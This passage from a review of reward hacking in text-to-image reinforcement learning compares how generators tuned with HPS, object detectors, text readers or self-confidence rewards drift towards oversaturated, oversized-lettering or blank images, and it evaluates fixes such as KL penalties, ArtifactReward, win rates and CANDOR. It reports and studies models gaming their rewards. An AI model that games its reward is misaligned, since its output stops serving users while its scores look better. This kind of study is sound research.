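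The problem exists only when training scales each group's rewards by that group's own spread, which Flow-GRPO's released code apparently doesn't do. A small gap between rewards can still reflect a real difference in quality, since some reward models use a narrow range of numbers. The harm depends on how much of the gap is error. If four images are equally good, the whole gap is error, and group scaling still turns it into a full-sized update.

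### What four rewards did to one generator

The most direct comparison of different rewards is by Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They tuned Janus-Pro, which builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. The training prompts were the same each time, but the reward was either HPS, an object detector, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge prompt fidelity, or HPS and the detector together. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, and they tracked eight automated scores along the way. For the smaller version of Janus-Pro, with about one billion parameters, the main changes were:

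| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Detector score, prompt-fidelity score | Vivid and oversaturated |
| Object detector | Detector score | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the requested objects |
| Prompt-fidelity model | Prompt-fidelity score | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the requested objects |
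| HPS and detector | Moderate, steadier gains | No general collapse | Still oversaturated |

PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. With HPS as the reward, the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

The changes in style make sense given what each reward measures. Bright colours raise HPS, and large, isolated objects are easier for a detector to find. A user who asked for a busy market might get one well-lit stall, and the image would still score well with the detector as long as it contained the requested items.

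Hong and colleagues also saw structural artefacts under every reward, including bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. These are harder to explain as something the rewards favoured. To test whether the rewards could detect such flaws, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images. Each pair shared a prompt and had one image that people had labelled free of artefacts and one with artefacts. A scorer got one point for ranking the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

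| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Prompt-fidelity model | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

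With 202 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points, so HPS and DeQA were no better than guessing. The aesthetic score did worse than chance and would, if anything, encourage artefacts like these. The detector's accuracy was low because it gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, though it was right in 46 of the other 59. Tuning with HPS or the detector therefore does little to discourage artefacts, which can spread as a side effect of other changes.

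### A judge for artefacts

ArtifactReward, in the last row, is Hong and colleagues' own scorer. It prompts the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a question about whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and the score is the probability that the model answers "no". An automatic procedure refines the question instead of training the model further. It starts with a simple version, collects the images that the model gets wrong, uses a language model to suggest better wordings, and keeps those that best separate clean images from flawed ones. The final wording mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic effects.

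The procedure used about 200 labelled samples. The paper doesn't describe a separate test set of pairs, so the accuracy of 0.80 may have been measured partly on images used to choose the wording. Accuracy on new images could be lower.

Hong and colleagues then tested the tuned generators on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge, with GPT-4o as the judge. The overall score weights consistency with the prompt at 70%, realism at 20% and aesthetics at 10%. They repeated the test with a larger version of Janus-Pro, at about seven billion parameters.

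| Reward | Smaller model, overall | Smaller model, realism | Larger model, overall | Larger model, realism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untuned) | 0.278 | 0.355 | 0.469 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.451 | 0.475 |
| Object detector | 0.329 | 0.410 | 0.469 | 0.517 |
| Prompt-fidelity model | 0.370 | 0.475 | 0.485 | 0.580 |
| HPS and detector | 0.379 | 0.481 | 0.516 | 0.570 |

On the smaller model, the overall score and its realism component rose under every reward, even though the researchers saw structural artefacts each time. On the larger model, realism fell when the reward was HPS or the detector. Perhaps the smaller model often failed to draw a recognisable scene before tuning, so tuning improved its realism despite the new flaws. GPT-4o may also have overlooked artefacts. Human ratings of the tuned generators could separate these explanations, but the paper reports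 no such ratings.

Adding ArtifactReward to each reward raised realism to at least 0.55 on the smaller model and 0.63 on the larger one. The aesthetic score fell in some cases, possibly because the images were less oversaturated. These results are promising, but ArtifactReward and the WISE judge are both general vision-language models and may miss the same flaws. Once ArtifactReward is part of the reward, it can also be hacked.

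In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues also report that tuning FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2 slightly raised its scores on UnifiedReward, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score, although the tuned model's sample images looked oversaturated. None of these four metrics had been used as the reward. The GenEval score did fall, from 62.9 to 59.3. A held-out metric can therefore fail as a check if it has the same bias as the reward.

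### When people preferred the untuned generator

In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare images from the untuned FLUX.1-dev, two stages of the same generator tuned with Flow-GRPO, and a version tuned with their own method, GDRO. Both methods tuned the generator to render written words, using the score from a text-recognition system as the reward.

Twenty-one people judged 20 randomly chosen sets of four images, one from each version. For each set, they picked separate winners for text accuracy, prompt alignment and general quality, giving 420 votes per question. They could also call a tie among the three tuned versions.

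| Version | Text-reading score | Votes, text accuracy | Votes, alignment | Votes, quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned | 0.58 | 1.90% | 26.67% | 33.10% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.48% | 33.10% | 33.81% |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier stage | 0.87 | 3.81% | 16.90% | 17.86% |
| Flow-GRPO, later stage | 0.95 | 6.19% | 9.52% | 8.09% |
| Tie among tuned versions | – | 82.62% | 13.81% | 7.14% |

The Flow-GRPO version with the highest text-reading score got the fewest votes for alignment and for quality. The untuned generator got about four times as many votes for quality, although hardly anyone picked it for text accuracy. The sample images may explain these votes, because Flow-GRPO had made the lettering huge and turned it to face the viewer, so that it crowded out the rest of the scene. One image showed a giant banner in place of a map.

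The text reader was partly responsible. In another example, GDRO drew words at a slant that a person would read as correct, but the text reader scored them only 0.50. A generator can therefore raise its reward by making its lettering larger and straighter, without spelling any better.

Raters judged text accuracy a tie in 82.62% of comparisons, although the automated scores were 0.87 and 0.95. An average difference of 0.08 would affect only a few of 20 images, so many ties would be likely even if the text reader were completely reliable.

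The 420 votes also carry less information than independent votes would, because all the raters saw the same 20 sets. With the correlations assumed earlier (0.05 for raters and 0.20 for prompts), they are worth about 71 independent votes. The untuned generator's lead over the later Flow-GRPO stage would then be 25 ± 14 percentage points for quality and 17 ± 13 for alignment. With a prompt correlation of 0.49, both margins of error would be about 19 points, and the lead in alignment would no longer be statistically significant.

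Showing four images at once also disadvantages Flow-GRPO. Its two versions are similar, so people who like that style split their votes between them. Together they got 26% of the quality votes, compared with 33% for the untuned generator. Pairwise comparisons would avoid this vote splitting. Still, the later version got fewer than half as many quality votes as the earlier one, which is consistent with worsening reward hacking.

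### Correcting a reward with another reward

Wang, Chen and colleagues wanted an automated score that would fall when reward hacking set in. They noticed that UnifiedReward's marks fell along with the human votes, and used this to correct the text-reading score $r$:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r\,(\hat{u} - 3) + 0.2$$

Here $\hat{u}$ is the average of UnifiedReward's marks for alignment, coherence and style, each from 1 to 5. They subtract 3 because the average is usually between 3 and 4, and add 0.2 only to make the charts easier to draw. For the later stage of Flow-GRPO, $\hat{u}$ was 3.29, so the corrected score is 0.954 × 0.29 + 0.2, or about 0.48. The untuned generator scored 0.45, the earlier Flow-GRPO stage 0.55 and GDRO 0.57. (GDRO's printed marks actually give 0.565, but this doesn't change the order.)

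The corrected score rightly puts the earlier Flow-GRPO stage above the later one. However, it also puts the later stage above the untuned generator, even though people strongly preferred the untuned generator on two of the three questions. That ranking might be reasonable for someone who cares mostly about the lettering, but it depends on the 3 in the formula. If the formula subtracted 3.2 instead, the untuned generator would rank higher.

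The larger weakness is that the correction relies on another reward model. Training with UnifiedReward produced the dark images in *Pref-GRPO*, and the model scored 92 of the 202 artefact pairs as ties. When the reward was GenEval, UnifiedReward's alignment mark rose as the images lost detail, because GenEval's prompts don't specify any. Wang, Chen and colleagues therefore left that mark out for GenEval, which was sensible, but someone had to look at the images to know it was necessary. They acknowledge that the score only follows the trend of reward hacking and can't measure it precisely.

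### Flow-GRPO's evidence of little reward hacking

These results seem to contradict Liu and colleagues, who say that "very little reward hacking occurred" with Flow-GRPO. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with three rewards, each with and without the KL penalty. They measured the quality scores on DrawBench, whose prompts are separate from the tuning tasks.

| Version | Score on the tuning task | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
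| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval, with penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Written words, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Written words, with penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore, with penalty | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

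These results are good evidence that the penalty helps. On the first two tasks, all four quality scores fell without the penalty, so they can at least reflect the damage. With the penalty, the task score was almost the same, and the quality scores stayed close to their original values or rose. Liu and colleagues say that stopping early doesn't have the same effect, because the penalized version eventually reaches the same high reward with better images, though it takes longer to train.

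In the PickScore runs without the penalty, every quality score rose, but different starting noise led to nearly identical images in a single style. These scores can't detect the sameness because each image may look fine on its own. The penalty prevented this collapse in variety.

Several differences could explain why the two papers' conclusions differ so much. *GDRO* used FLUX.1-dev, and its main text doesn't give the KL setting for its Flow-GRPO runs. If the penalty was weak or absent, those runs correspond to the versions that Liu and colleagues also found to be damaged. The raters in *GDRO* also judged images for the task's own prompts, where oversized lettering does the most harm, and DrawBench scores might not reflect that harm. Liu and colleagues report only automated measures of quality, and they admit that reward hacking still occurs for some prompts. Their results support using the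 penalty, but can't show that people would like images from a model trained with it as much as the original model's images.

### Combining several rewards

Averaging several rewards reduces the errors they don't have in common. In the selection example, averaging two rewards with equal and independent errors would raise the real share of a gain from one half to two thirds, and averaging four would raise it to 80%. But if half of each reward's error variance is common to all the rewards, the real share can't exceed two thirds, however many rewards the average includes.

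The experiments are consistent with this. Hong and colleagues found that combining HPS with the detector made training steadier and gave the best overall WISE score of the four rewards on both sizes of Janus-Pro. But neither HPS nor the detector was very good at spotting artefacts, and the artefacts remained. In *Pref-GRPO*, adding CLIP to HPSv2 reduced the oversaturation without removing it.

Another drawback of a weighted sum is that a large rise in one reward can make up for a fall in another. To avoid this, Ba and colleagues generate images for each prompt in advance and keep those on the Pareto front, meaning that no other image is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. Tuning then moves the generator's scores towards those of the kept images. Because images for that prompt have already reached these scores, tuning is less likely to aim for an impossible target.

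They apply this fixed version to weaker reward models, which they expect to be easier to hack. CLIP predicted human choices correctly 60% of the time and HPS 73%, compared with 88% for ICT and HP, the two strongest. ICT and one of the two test datasets come from earlier work by Ba and colleagues, so the comparison may favour ICT. During training, a vision-language model checks for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, the program drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. Training can then continue with the stronger rewards, whose targets improve as it goes on.

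Ba and colleagues also suggest reporting how many images improve on every reward at once, because an average can rise while many images get worse. With their method, 48% of images improved on every reward when there were two rewards, and 17% did when there were four. If each reward were an independent coin toss, the figures would be 25% and 6%. They also report a win rate of nearly 80% in human evaluations, which is more relevant than the 48% or the 17%. But the method changes the targets, the choice of rewards and the stopping rule together, so we can't tell from the win rate which change matters most.

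### Replacing scores with win rates

Wang, Li and colleagues propose replacing each image's score with its win rate against the other images for the same prompt. A model judge picks the better image in every pair, and an image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a group of eight, each image is compared with the other seven.

They say using win rates helps because win rates are more spread out than scores, which avoids the illusory advantage. But their formula still divides by the group's standard deviation, as it did with scores. If four images have a clear order, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The rewards from 0.281 to 0.284 produced the same advantages, so a wider spread can't be the whole explanation.

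Win rates limit the advantage a single unusual image can get. In a group of eight, an image whose score is far above seven equal scores gets an advantage of 2.65. With win rates, the top image in a clear ranking gets only 1.53, however large its lead. This could matter if the first hacked images have unusually high rewards, though *Pref-GRPO* doesn't test this explanation.

One experiment separates the effect of win rates from that of the new judge. The researchers kept UnifiedReward's scores but converted them into win rates. This greatly reduced the drift towards dark images. The table compares this version with the others on GenEval, the aesthetic score and UniGenBench, the researchers' own benchmark of prompt fidelity.

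| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untuned) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the new pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 6.52 |

Only 0.70 points of the 5.84-point improvement over UnifiedReward scores on UniGenBench came with the switch to win rates, and the rest came with the new judge. Win rates may still be worth using for stability, since anyone with an ordinary reward model can calculate them with almost no extra computation. With eight images per group, the pairwise judge raised the time spent on rewards from three to seven seconds per training step.

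The method still worked well when the researchers reversed 10% of the judge's decisions at random, with its UniGenBench score falling only to 67.92. However, random mistakes are easier to handle than a consistent bias because they largely cancel out. A judge that always preferred the brighter image would still push the generator towards brightness, whether it gave scores or picked winners. *Pref-GRPO* doesn't include a human comparison of the tuned generators, so the evidence that people would see less reward hacking is limited to its sample images and automated scores.

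### Limiting the updates

*GRPO-Guard* repairs clipping, a safeguard in Flow-GRPO. For each sampling step, the training program calculates the ratio of the step's current probability to its probability when the images were made. If this ratio leaves a narrow range around 1, clipping is supposed to stop the image from changing the generator further in that direction. But the ratios in Flow-GRPO were biased, and the upper limit never took effect, so images with a positive advantage could change the generator too much. *GRPO-Guard* corrects the bias so that both limits take effect about equally often.

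In a human comparison, *GRPO-Guard* showed a clear advantage in image quality over Flow-GRPO, but the main experiments left out the KL penalty, so the baseline was a form of Flow-GRPO already known to damage images. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, *GRPO-Guard* also used a third of the original learning rate, which could reduce the damage by itself. In a separate test of rendering text in images, both methods had the penalty, and *GRPO-Guard* learned faster and reached a higher "gold score". That score combines the outputs of other reward models, so it has the same weakness as GDRO's correction.

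Like the KL penalty, clipping restricts both good and bad changes. But while the penalty limits the total distance from the original generator, clipping limits only each update, so a consistent bias can still add up over thousands of small updates.

### Flattening the reward

Kim and Sim try to make the reward itself harder to exploit. Before calculating the gradient, their method changes the image slightly in the direction that lowers its reward $r$ the most:

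$$x' = x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x r(x) \rVert}$$

Here $x$ is the image and $\rho$ is the size of the change. The generator then learns from the gradient at the changed image $x'$. If a high reward depends on a fragile pattern of pixels, the reward disappears after the change, so the generator gains little from producing that pattern. The method makes a similar small change to the generator's weights.

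In one test on DrawBench, ordinary tuning with HPSv2 lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's PickScore from 21.02 to 20.96, while the flattened version raised it to 21.12. The HPSv2 score also rose more with flattening. The PickScore differences are small, but the other tuning methods tested on this generator also improved with flattening. These scores again come from preference models, and the accompanying human evaluation had only 17 annotators.

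The method requires a reward with a usable gradient, so it can't use GenEval's pass-or-fail rules. For Flow-GRPO, a similar approach might score several slightly altered copies of each image and keep the lowest score. In both cases, flattening should work best against fragile patterns. HPS would probably still give an oversaturated sunset a high score after a tiny change to its pixels, because the image would still be oversaturated.

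## When the generator's own confidence is the reward

An intrinsic reward such as self-confidence avoids the errors of preference models and detectors. But some images are easy for a generator to predict for reasons unrelated to the prompt, and tuning can favour these images, just as it favours bright colours when a preference model gives them higher scores.

### From recovered noise to a reward

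Kim and Cho call their method SOLACE. It keeps the Flow-GRPO training loop and replaces the reward. The generator makes a group of 16 images for a prompt, and the training program then scores each one in five steps:

1. It takes the finished image $z_0$ in its compressed form.
2. It draws some noise $\epsilon$ and blends it with the image, giving $z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$.
3. It gives the network the blend, the noise level $t$ and the prompt. The network predicts the velocity $v$, which should equal the noise minus the image. Adding the image back gives an estimate of the noise, $\hat\epsilon = v + z_0$.
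4. It calculates the mean squared error between $\hat\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, averaged over eight samples of noise.
5. It takes the negative logarithm of that error, repeats the process at several noise levels and averages the results.

As a formula, with $K$ noise samples and a set $\mathcal{T}$ of noise levels, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} -\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{m=1}^{K}\big\lVert \hat\epsilon_t^{(m)} - \epsilon^{(m)} \big\rVert^2 + \delta\right)$$

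where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents a logarithm of zero. An error of 0.4 gives a score of 0.92 and an error of 0.2 gives 1.61, so halving the error always adds about 0.69. All the images in a group get the same eight noise samples, which keeps luck out of the comparison.

The generator makes its images with guidance, but the program scores them without it. The scoring network is the current version of the generator, so the reward changes during training. Kim and Cho also tried scoring with guidance and scoring with a frozen copy of the original generator, and both gave somewhat worse benchmark results.

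The idea comes from score distillation, in which a trained image generator evaluates the output of a program that builds 3D objects. Kim and Cho expect a network trained on a huge collection of captioned images to have learned what real images look like and which captions go with them. If so, its predictions should be less accurate for an image that looks wrong or doesn't fit the prompt.

To test this, they compared images made with 10 steps and no guidance, 10 steps with guidance, and 20 steps with guidance. Self-confidence rose with each setting, as did the visible quality of the images. The same network scored all the images, so a difference between scorers can't explain the rise.

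### Why blank images score well

A little algebra shows what self-confidence measures. The blend can also be written as $z_t = z_0 + t(\epsilon - z_0)$, so anyone who knew the exact velocity could subtract it and get the original image back. The network's predicted velocity therefore implies a guess at the image, $\hat z_0 = z_t - t\,v$, and the two errors are tied together:

$$\hat\epsilon - \epsilon = \frac{z_0 - \hat z_0}{t}$$

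At any given noise level, recovering the noise is the same task as guessing the image from a noisy copy. A plain grey wall is easier to guess than a crowded fish market, even if the prompt asked for the fish market and the generator drew it perfectly.

In some of Kim and Cho's training runs, average self-confidence suddenly surged and kept rising, and the generator then produced blank or textureless images. Two choices set off the collapse: applying the training update to more than the last 60% of the sampling steps, and turning guidance off while the generator made its images. The KL penalty alone didn't prevent it, so Kim and Cho train only on the later steps and keep guidance on. For FLUX.1-dev, they cut the trained share to half of the steps for stability.

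Increasing the group size from 16 to 32 images per prompt also gave poor results. The tuned generator's GenEval score was 0.61, below the untuned generator's 0.65, and its ImageReward score fell from 0.84 to 0.16. Kim and Cho attribute this to having fewer different prompts in each batch.

These safeguards make the blank image harder to reach, but it still has a high reward. Kim and Cho argue that scoring each image with its prompt reduces the pull towards images that are easy whatever the prompt says, though they concede that some pull remains. They checked CLIPScore on prompts with rare combinations of concepts, and it hardly changed (0.2752 before tuning and 0.2746 after). The variety among 64 images per prompt didn't fall either. Both checks use CLIP's vectors, which would probably miss a modest loss of background detail.

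The link between plainness and predictability also appears outside SOLACE. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, altered the sampling procedure to look for the images to which a diffusion model gives the highest probability. They got blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on the noise level at which they switched to the altered procedure. The training data contained no cartoons. Blurring photographs of faces always raised the probability the model gave them, and more blur raised it further.

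They also compared these probabilities with each image's PNG file size. PNG compression stores flat areas in very little space, so a small file means a simple image. The correlation between probability and simplicity was 97%, but six sevenths of the images in that test were artificially blurred copies. The blur would produce a strong correlation almost by itself, so the figure would probably be lower for ordinary images. Probability is also not the same as self-confidence, though the two are related because a weighted average of denoising errors gives a bound on an image's probability.

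### Rewarding uncertainty instead

Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, noticed the same plainness in a different kind of generator and drew the opposite conclusion about what to reward. They worked with Janus-Pro, which picks each piece of an image, called a token, from a fixed vocabulary. Before each choice, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal:

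$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V} \log\frac{1/V}{p_i}$$

Here $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. With a vocabulary of four and equal probabilities, self-certainty is 0. It rises to 0.43 if one token has a probability of 0.70 and the others 0.10 each, and to 2.08 if those probabilities are 0.97 and 0.01. The reward in IRIS is the negative of this value, summed over all the tokens, so training favours the images the network was least certain about.

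The idea came from watching two models during training with external rewards. A language model's self-certainty rose as it learned to solve maths problems, whereas Janus-Pro's fell as it learned to make images that scored better. Chen and colleagues think that image generators with high self-certainty produce uniform, oversimplified pictures that people like less.

Experiments with Janus-Pro support rewarding lower certainty. The model first writes a description of the scene in text tokens and then draws it in image tokens. When training raised certainty on the image tokens, four external scores fell rapidly. Lowering certainty on the image tokens alone worked at first but went wrong after about 200 steps. Lowering it on both text and image tokens worked best.

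Rewarding uncertainty can also go too far. When Chen and colleagues maximized it directly by gradient descent, the generator was making meaningless images within a few hundred steps, because completely random output is the most uncertain. GRPO stays closer to sensible pictures because it can only select among images the generator actually makes. This slows the drift towards randomness, but the reward still favors it.

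On the world-knowledge benchmark WISE, IRIS raised the smaller Janus-Pro's overall score from 0.278 to 0.376, about as high as Hong and colleagues got by combining HPS with a detector. The larger model's score barely changed, from 0.469 to 0.471, whereas the combined external rewards had clearly improved it. With IRIS, the larger model's realism and aesthetic scores rose, but its consistency with the prompt fell from 0.434 to 0.421. One might expect this from a reward that favors richer images but does not directly check their content.

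SOLACE rewards high self-confidence and IRIS rewards low self-certainty, but the two rewards measure different things. Self-certainty is how strongly the network favors some options over others before it picks the next piece of an image. Self-confidence is how accurately the network reconstructs a finished image that it can partly see through noise. A generator could consider a hundred designs for a market stall equally likely and still accurately denoise the one it drew. Both rewards could therefore help in their own settings, although plain images tend to score high on both measures. That tendency fits the two failures, in which SOLACE collapses into blank images and rewarding uncertainty without restraint produces visual gibberish.

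### Ranking images for the same prompt

Flow-GRPO subtracts the average reward of a prompt's images from each image's reward, so self-confidence is a useful reward only if it ranks those images correctly. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) tested this in *CANDOR* by having the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium make 16 images for each test prompt, with a guidance scale of 7. They used GenEval's detector or a text reader to judge whether each image was correct, and measured complexity by the logarithm of the PNG file size.

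| Within one prompt's images | GenEval prompts | Written-word prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation of self-confidence with complexity | −0.75 | −0.74 |
| Correlation of self-confidence with the same score calculated without the prompt | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Concordance of self-confidence with correctness | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Concordance of complexity with correctness | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Complexity accounts for a little over half of the variation in self-confidence, and self-confidence is no better than chance at picking the correct image. The last row shows that simple images are about as likely to be correct as complex ones, which helps explain why a score that mostly measures simplicity contains little information about correctness.

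The correlation of 0.999 undermines Kim and Cho's argument that the prompt protects the reward, because the program would rank a group's images almost identically if it scored them without the prompt. Another measurement by Lee and colleagues suggests why. On a fixed set of the untuned generator's images, the prompt reduced the denoising error by only about 2% on average, because most of the picture is already visible through the noise.

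Self-confidence did slightly better under training conditions. With a guidance scale of 4.5 and the training prompts, its concordance was 0.55 for composition and 0.52 for written words, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. But its correlations with complexity were still −0.72 and −0.65. Because the reward is tied only weakly to correctness and strongly to simplicity, training on it will mainly make the images simpler.

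Detector errors can't explain the result at a guidance scale of 7. Suppose half the images are correct and the detector misjudges 17% of all images at random. A true concordance of 0.65 would then appear as 0.60, which is still clearly above chance. A detector probably also finds objects more easily in simple scenes, and that bias would have favoured self-confidence.

The test counts an image as correct if it matches the prompt, so it doesn't show whether self-confidence is higher for a realistic image than for an unrealistic one made for the same prompt. Kim and Cho hoped self-confidence would reflect both prompt fidelity and realism.

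### Why the earlier test looked good

The result is consistent with Kim and Cho's comparison of sampling settings, because a score can rise with quality from one setting to another and still rank images badly within each setting. In the hypothetical example below, the prompt asks for a harbour with three boats. Each setting produces one plain image with two boats and one detailed image with all three.

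| Sampling setting | Self-confidence, plain image with two boats | Self-confidence, detailed image with three boats | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 steps, no guidance | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 20 steps, with guidance | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The average self-confidence score rises with the better setting, perhaps because leftover noise and broken shapes are hard to predict. But within each row, the wrong image scores 0.20 higher, so the averages alone would misleadingly suggest that self-confidence tracks quality.

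All the images in a training group come from one setting, so they share a row. Subtracting the row's average removes the difference between the rows and leaves +0.10 for the wrong image and −0.10 for the right one. Training therefore makes two-boat harbours more likely.

The three real settings may also have differed in how plain their images were, and that alone could have changed self-confidence. A more relevant test would keep the settings and prompt fixed and ask people to compare images with high and low self-confidence.

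### Measuring how much the prompt helps

Reversing the sign of self-confidence wouldn't help, because the reward would then simply favour complicated images. Lee and colleagues instead compare the network's errors with and without the prompt:

$$D = \log \text{MSE}(\varnothing) - \log \text{MSE}(c)$$

$\text{MSE}(c)$ is the generator's prediction error with the prompt $c$, and $\text{MSE}(\varnothing)$ is its prediction error with an empty prompt. Both use the same image and the same noise. Generators that support guidance can already make both predictions.

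Suppose an image's complexity multiplies both errors by a factor $k$, so that $\text{MSE}(\varnothing) = k\,a_\varnothing$ and $\text{MSE}(c) = k\,a_c$. Then

$$D = \log(k\,a_\varnothing) - \log(k\,a_c) = \log a_\varnothing - \log a_c$$

and the complexity has disappeared. Returning to the harbour, some invented errors show the effect:

| Image | Error without prompt | Error with prompt | Self-confidence | $D$ |
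| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain, two boats | 0.100 | 0.099 | 2.31 | 0.010 |
| Detailed, three boats | 0.400 | 0.380 | 0.97 | 0.051 |
| Three boats, twice as hard to predict | 0.800 | 0.760 | 0.27 | 0.051 |

Self-confidence scores the plain image much higher than the images with three boats. $D$ ranks the three-boat images higher because the prompt reduces their errors by 5% and the plain image's error by only 1%. Doubling both errors leaves $D$ unchanged.

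The cancellation depends on complexity multiplying both errors by the same factor. If complexity instead added 0.4 to each error of the second image, $D$ would drop from 0.051 to 0.025. In practice the cancellation seems to work fairly well. The correlation between $D$ and complexity was 0.12 on GenEval prompts and 0.11 on written-word prompts, so $D$ tends to be slightly higher for detailed images.

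There is also a theoretical motivation. If denoising errors stood in exactly for log probabilities, $D$ would equal

$$\log p(\text{image} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{image}) = \log p(\text{prompt} \mid \text{image}) - \log p(\text{prompt})$$

The last term is the same for every image in a group, so $D$ would rank images by how strongly each one indicates its prompt. But the errors only give bounds on the probabilities, and the difference between two bounds may not be close to the difference between the true values. Lee and colleagues therefore treat the equation as motivation.

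$D$ picked the correct image in 60% of pairs on GenEval prompts and 63% on written-word prompts. Statistically removing the remaining effect of complexity did not change these accuracies. Adding self-confidence back to $D$ lowered them to 57% and 60%.

Most of the useful information comes from the noisier blends. At the lowest noise level, where nearly all of the image is visible, $D$ was close to chance. Leaving out the two lowest levels raised the concordance to 0.62 and 0.65. Lee and colleagues kept those levels in training to match SOLACE's recipe.

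A concordance of 0.60 is a weak signal. By the rough conversion used earlier for external rewards, only about 10% of a selected gain in $D$ would be real on GenEval prompts, and about 16% on written-word prompts. Over thousands of updates this may be enough, provided the remaining errors aren't all in the same direction.

### What training on each reward did

Lee and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 iterations with CANDOR as the only reward. They also used the same recipe to train a version on plain self-confidence.

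| | Untuned | Trained on self-confidence | Trained on CANDOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenEval | 0.687 | 0.474 | 0.706 |
| Written words | 0.626 | 0.446 | 0.704 |
| File size, GenEval images (KiB) | 334 | 213 | 374 |
| File size, written-word images (KiB) | 377 | 203 | 418 |

The version trained on self-confidence scored below the untuned generator on every metric, and its image files were 36% smaller on GenEval prompts and 46% smaller on written-word prompts. The ranking test predicts these results. They are stronger evidence than the correlations because they show what the reward does to a generator.

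However, Kim and Cho's public checkpoint shows no such loss, even though the reported settings are nearly the same. One difference is that Kim and Cho use the same noise samples for every image in a group, while Lee and colleagues draw new ones for each image. Drawing new samples should make the comparisons noisier, but it gives no obvious reason for images to become simpler. Perhaps training on self-confidence is so prone to collapse that small differences between runs determine whether it happens. Repeated runs with different seeds could settle this.

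CANDOR's largest gain was 7.8 points, in written words. With 1,018 test prompts, the margin of error for that difference can't be much more than 4 points, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance variation in the images. The GenEval gain of 1.9 points is less certain. With four images for each of 553 prompts, the margin would be nearly 3 points if all the images were independent, though using the same starting noise for both versions should narrow it. Neither margin includes the variation between training runs, and Lee and colleagues report one seed.

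Because guidance also exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes, CANDOR might only have taught the generator to imitate a higher guidance scale. Lee and colleagues checked this by testing the untuned generator at five scales from 4.5 to 13. Its best written-word score was 0.644, well short of CANDOR's 0.704, but its best GenEval score was 0.690, close to CANDOR's 0.706. Stronger guidance also didn't reproduce CANDOR's gains on the aesthetic score or on three preference models. It therefore doesn't explain the improvement in written words, but it does give nearly the same GenEval result without tuning.

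A generator could inflate $D$ by getting worse at predicting without the prompt, since that raises the first error. This doesn't seem to have happened. On a fixed set of images, the tuned generator's error without the prompt was slightly lower than before tuning, and its error with the prompt was practically unchanged.

The generator could also cheat by enlarging text, which would be harder to notice. If the prompt asks for a sign that reads HARBOUR, larger letters would probably increase the share of the picture that the prompt helps to predict. People disliked the huge lettering in *GDRO*, so anyone testing CANDOR with human raters should check for it.

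Lee and colleagues also continued training three public Flow-GRPO models with CANDOR. PickScore and ImageReward rose for all three, but UnifiedReward fell for the model first tuned on GenEval (from 3.27 to 3.20) and for the one first tuned to render text (from 3.16 to 3.11). In *GDRO*, UnifiedReward was the score that fell along with human votes, so the gains in PickScore and ImageReward aren't enough to show that people would prefer the new images.

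These results all come from a single base model, and the main text reports no human study. CANDOR also takes two network evaluations for each noise sample instead of one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that CANDOR can't target a particular kind of preference.

### Other intrinsic rewards

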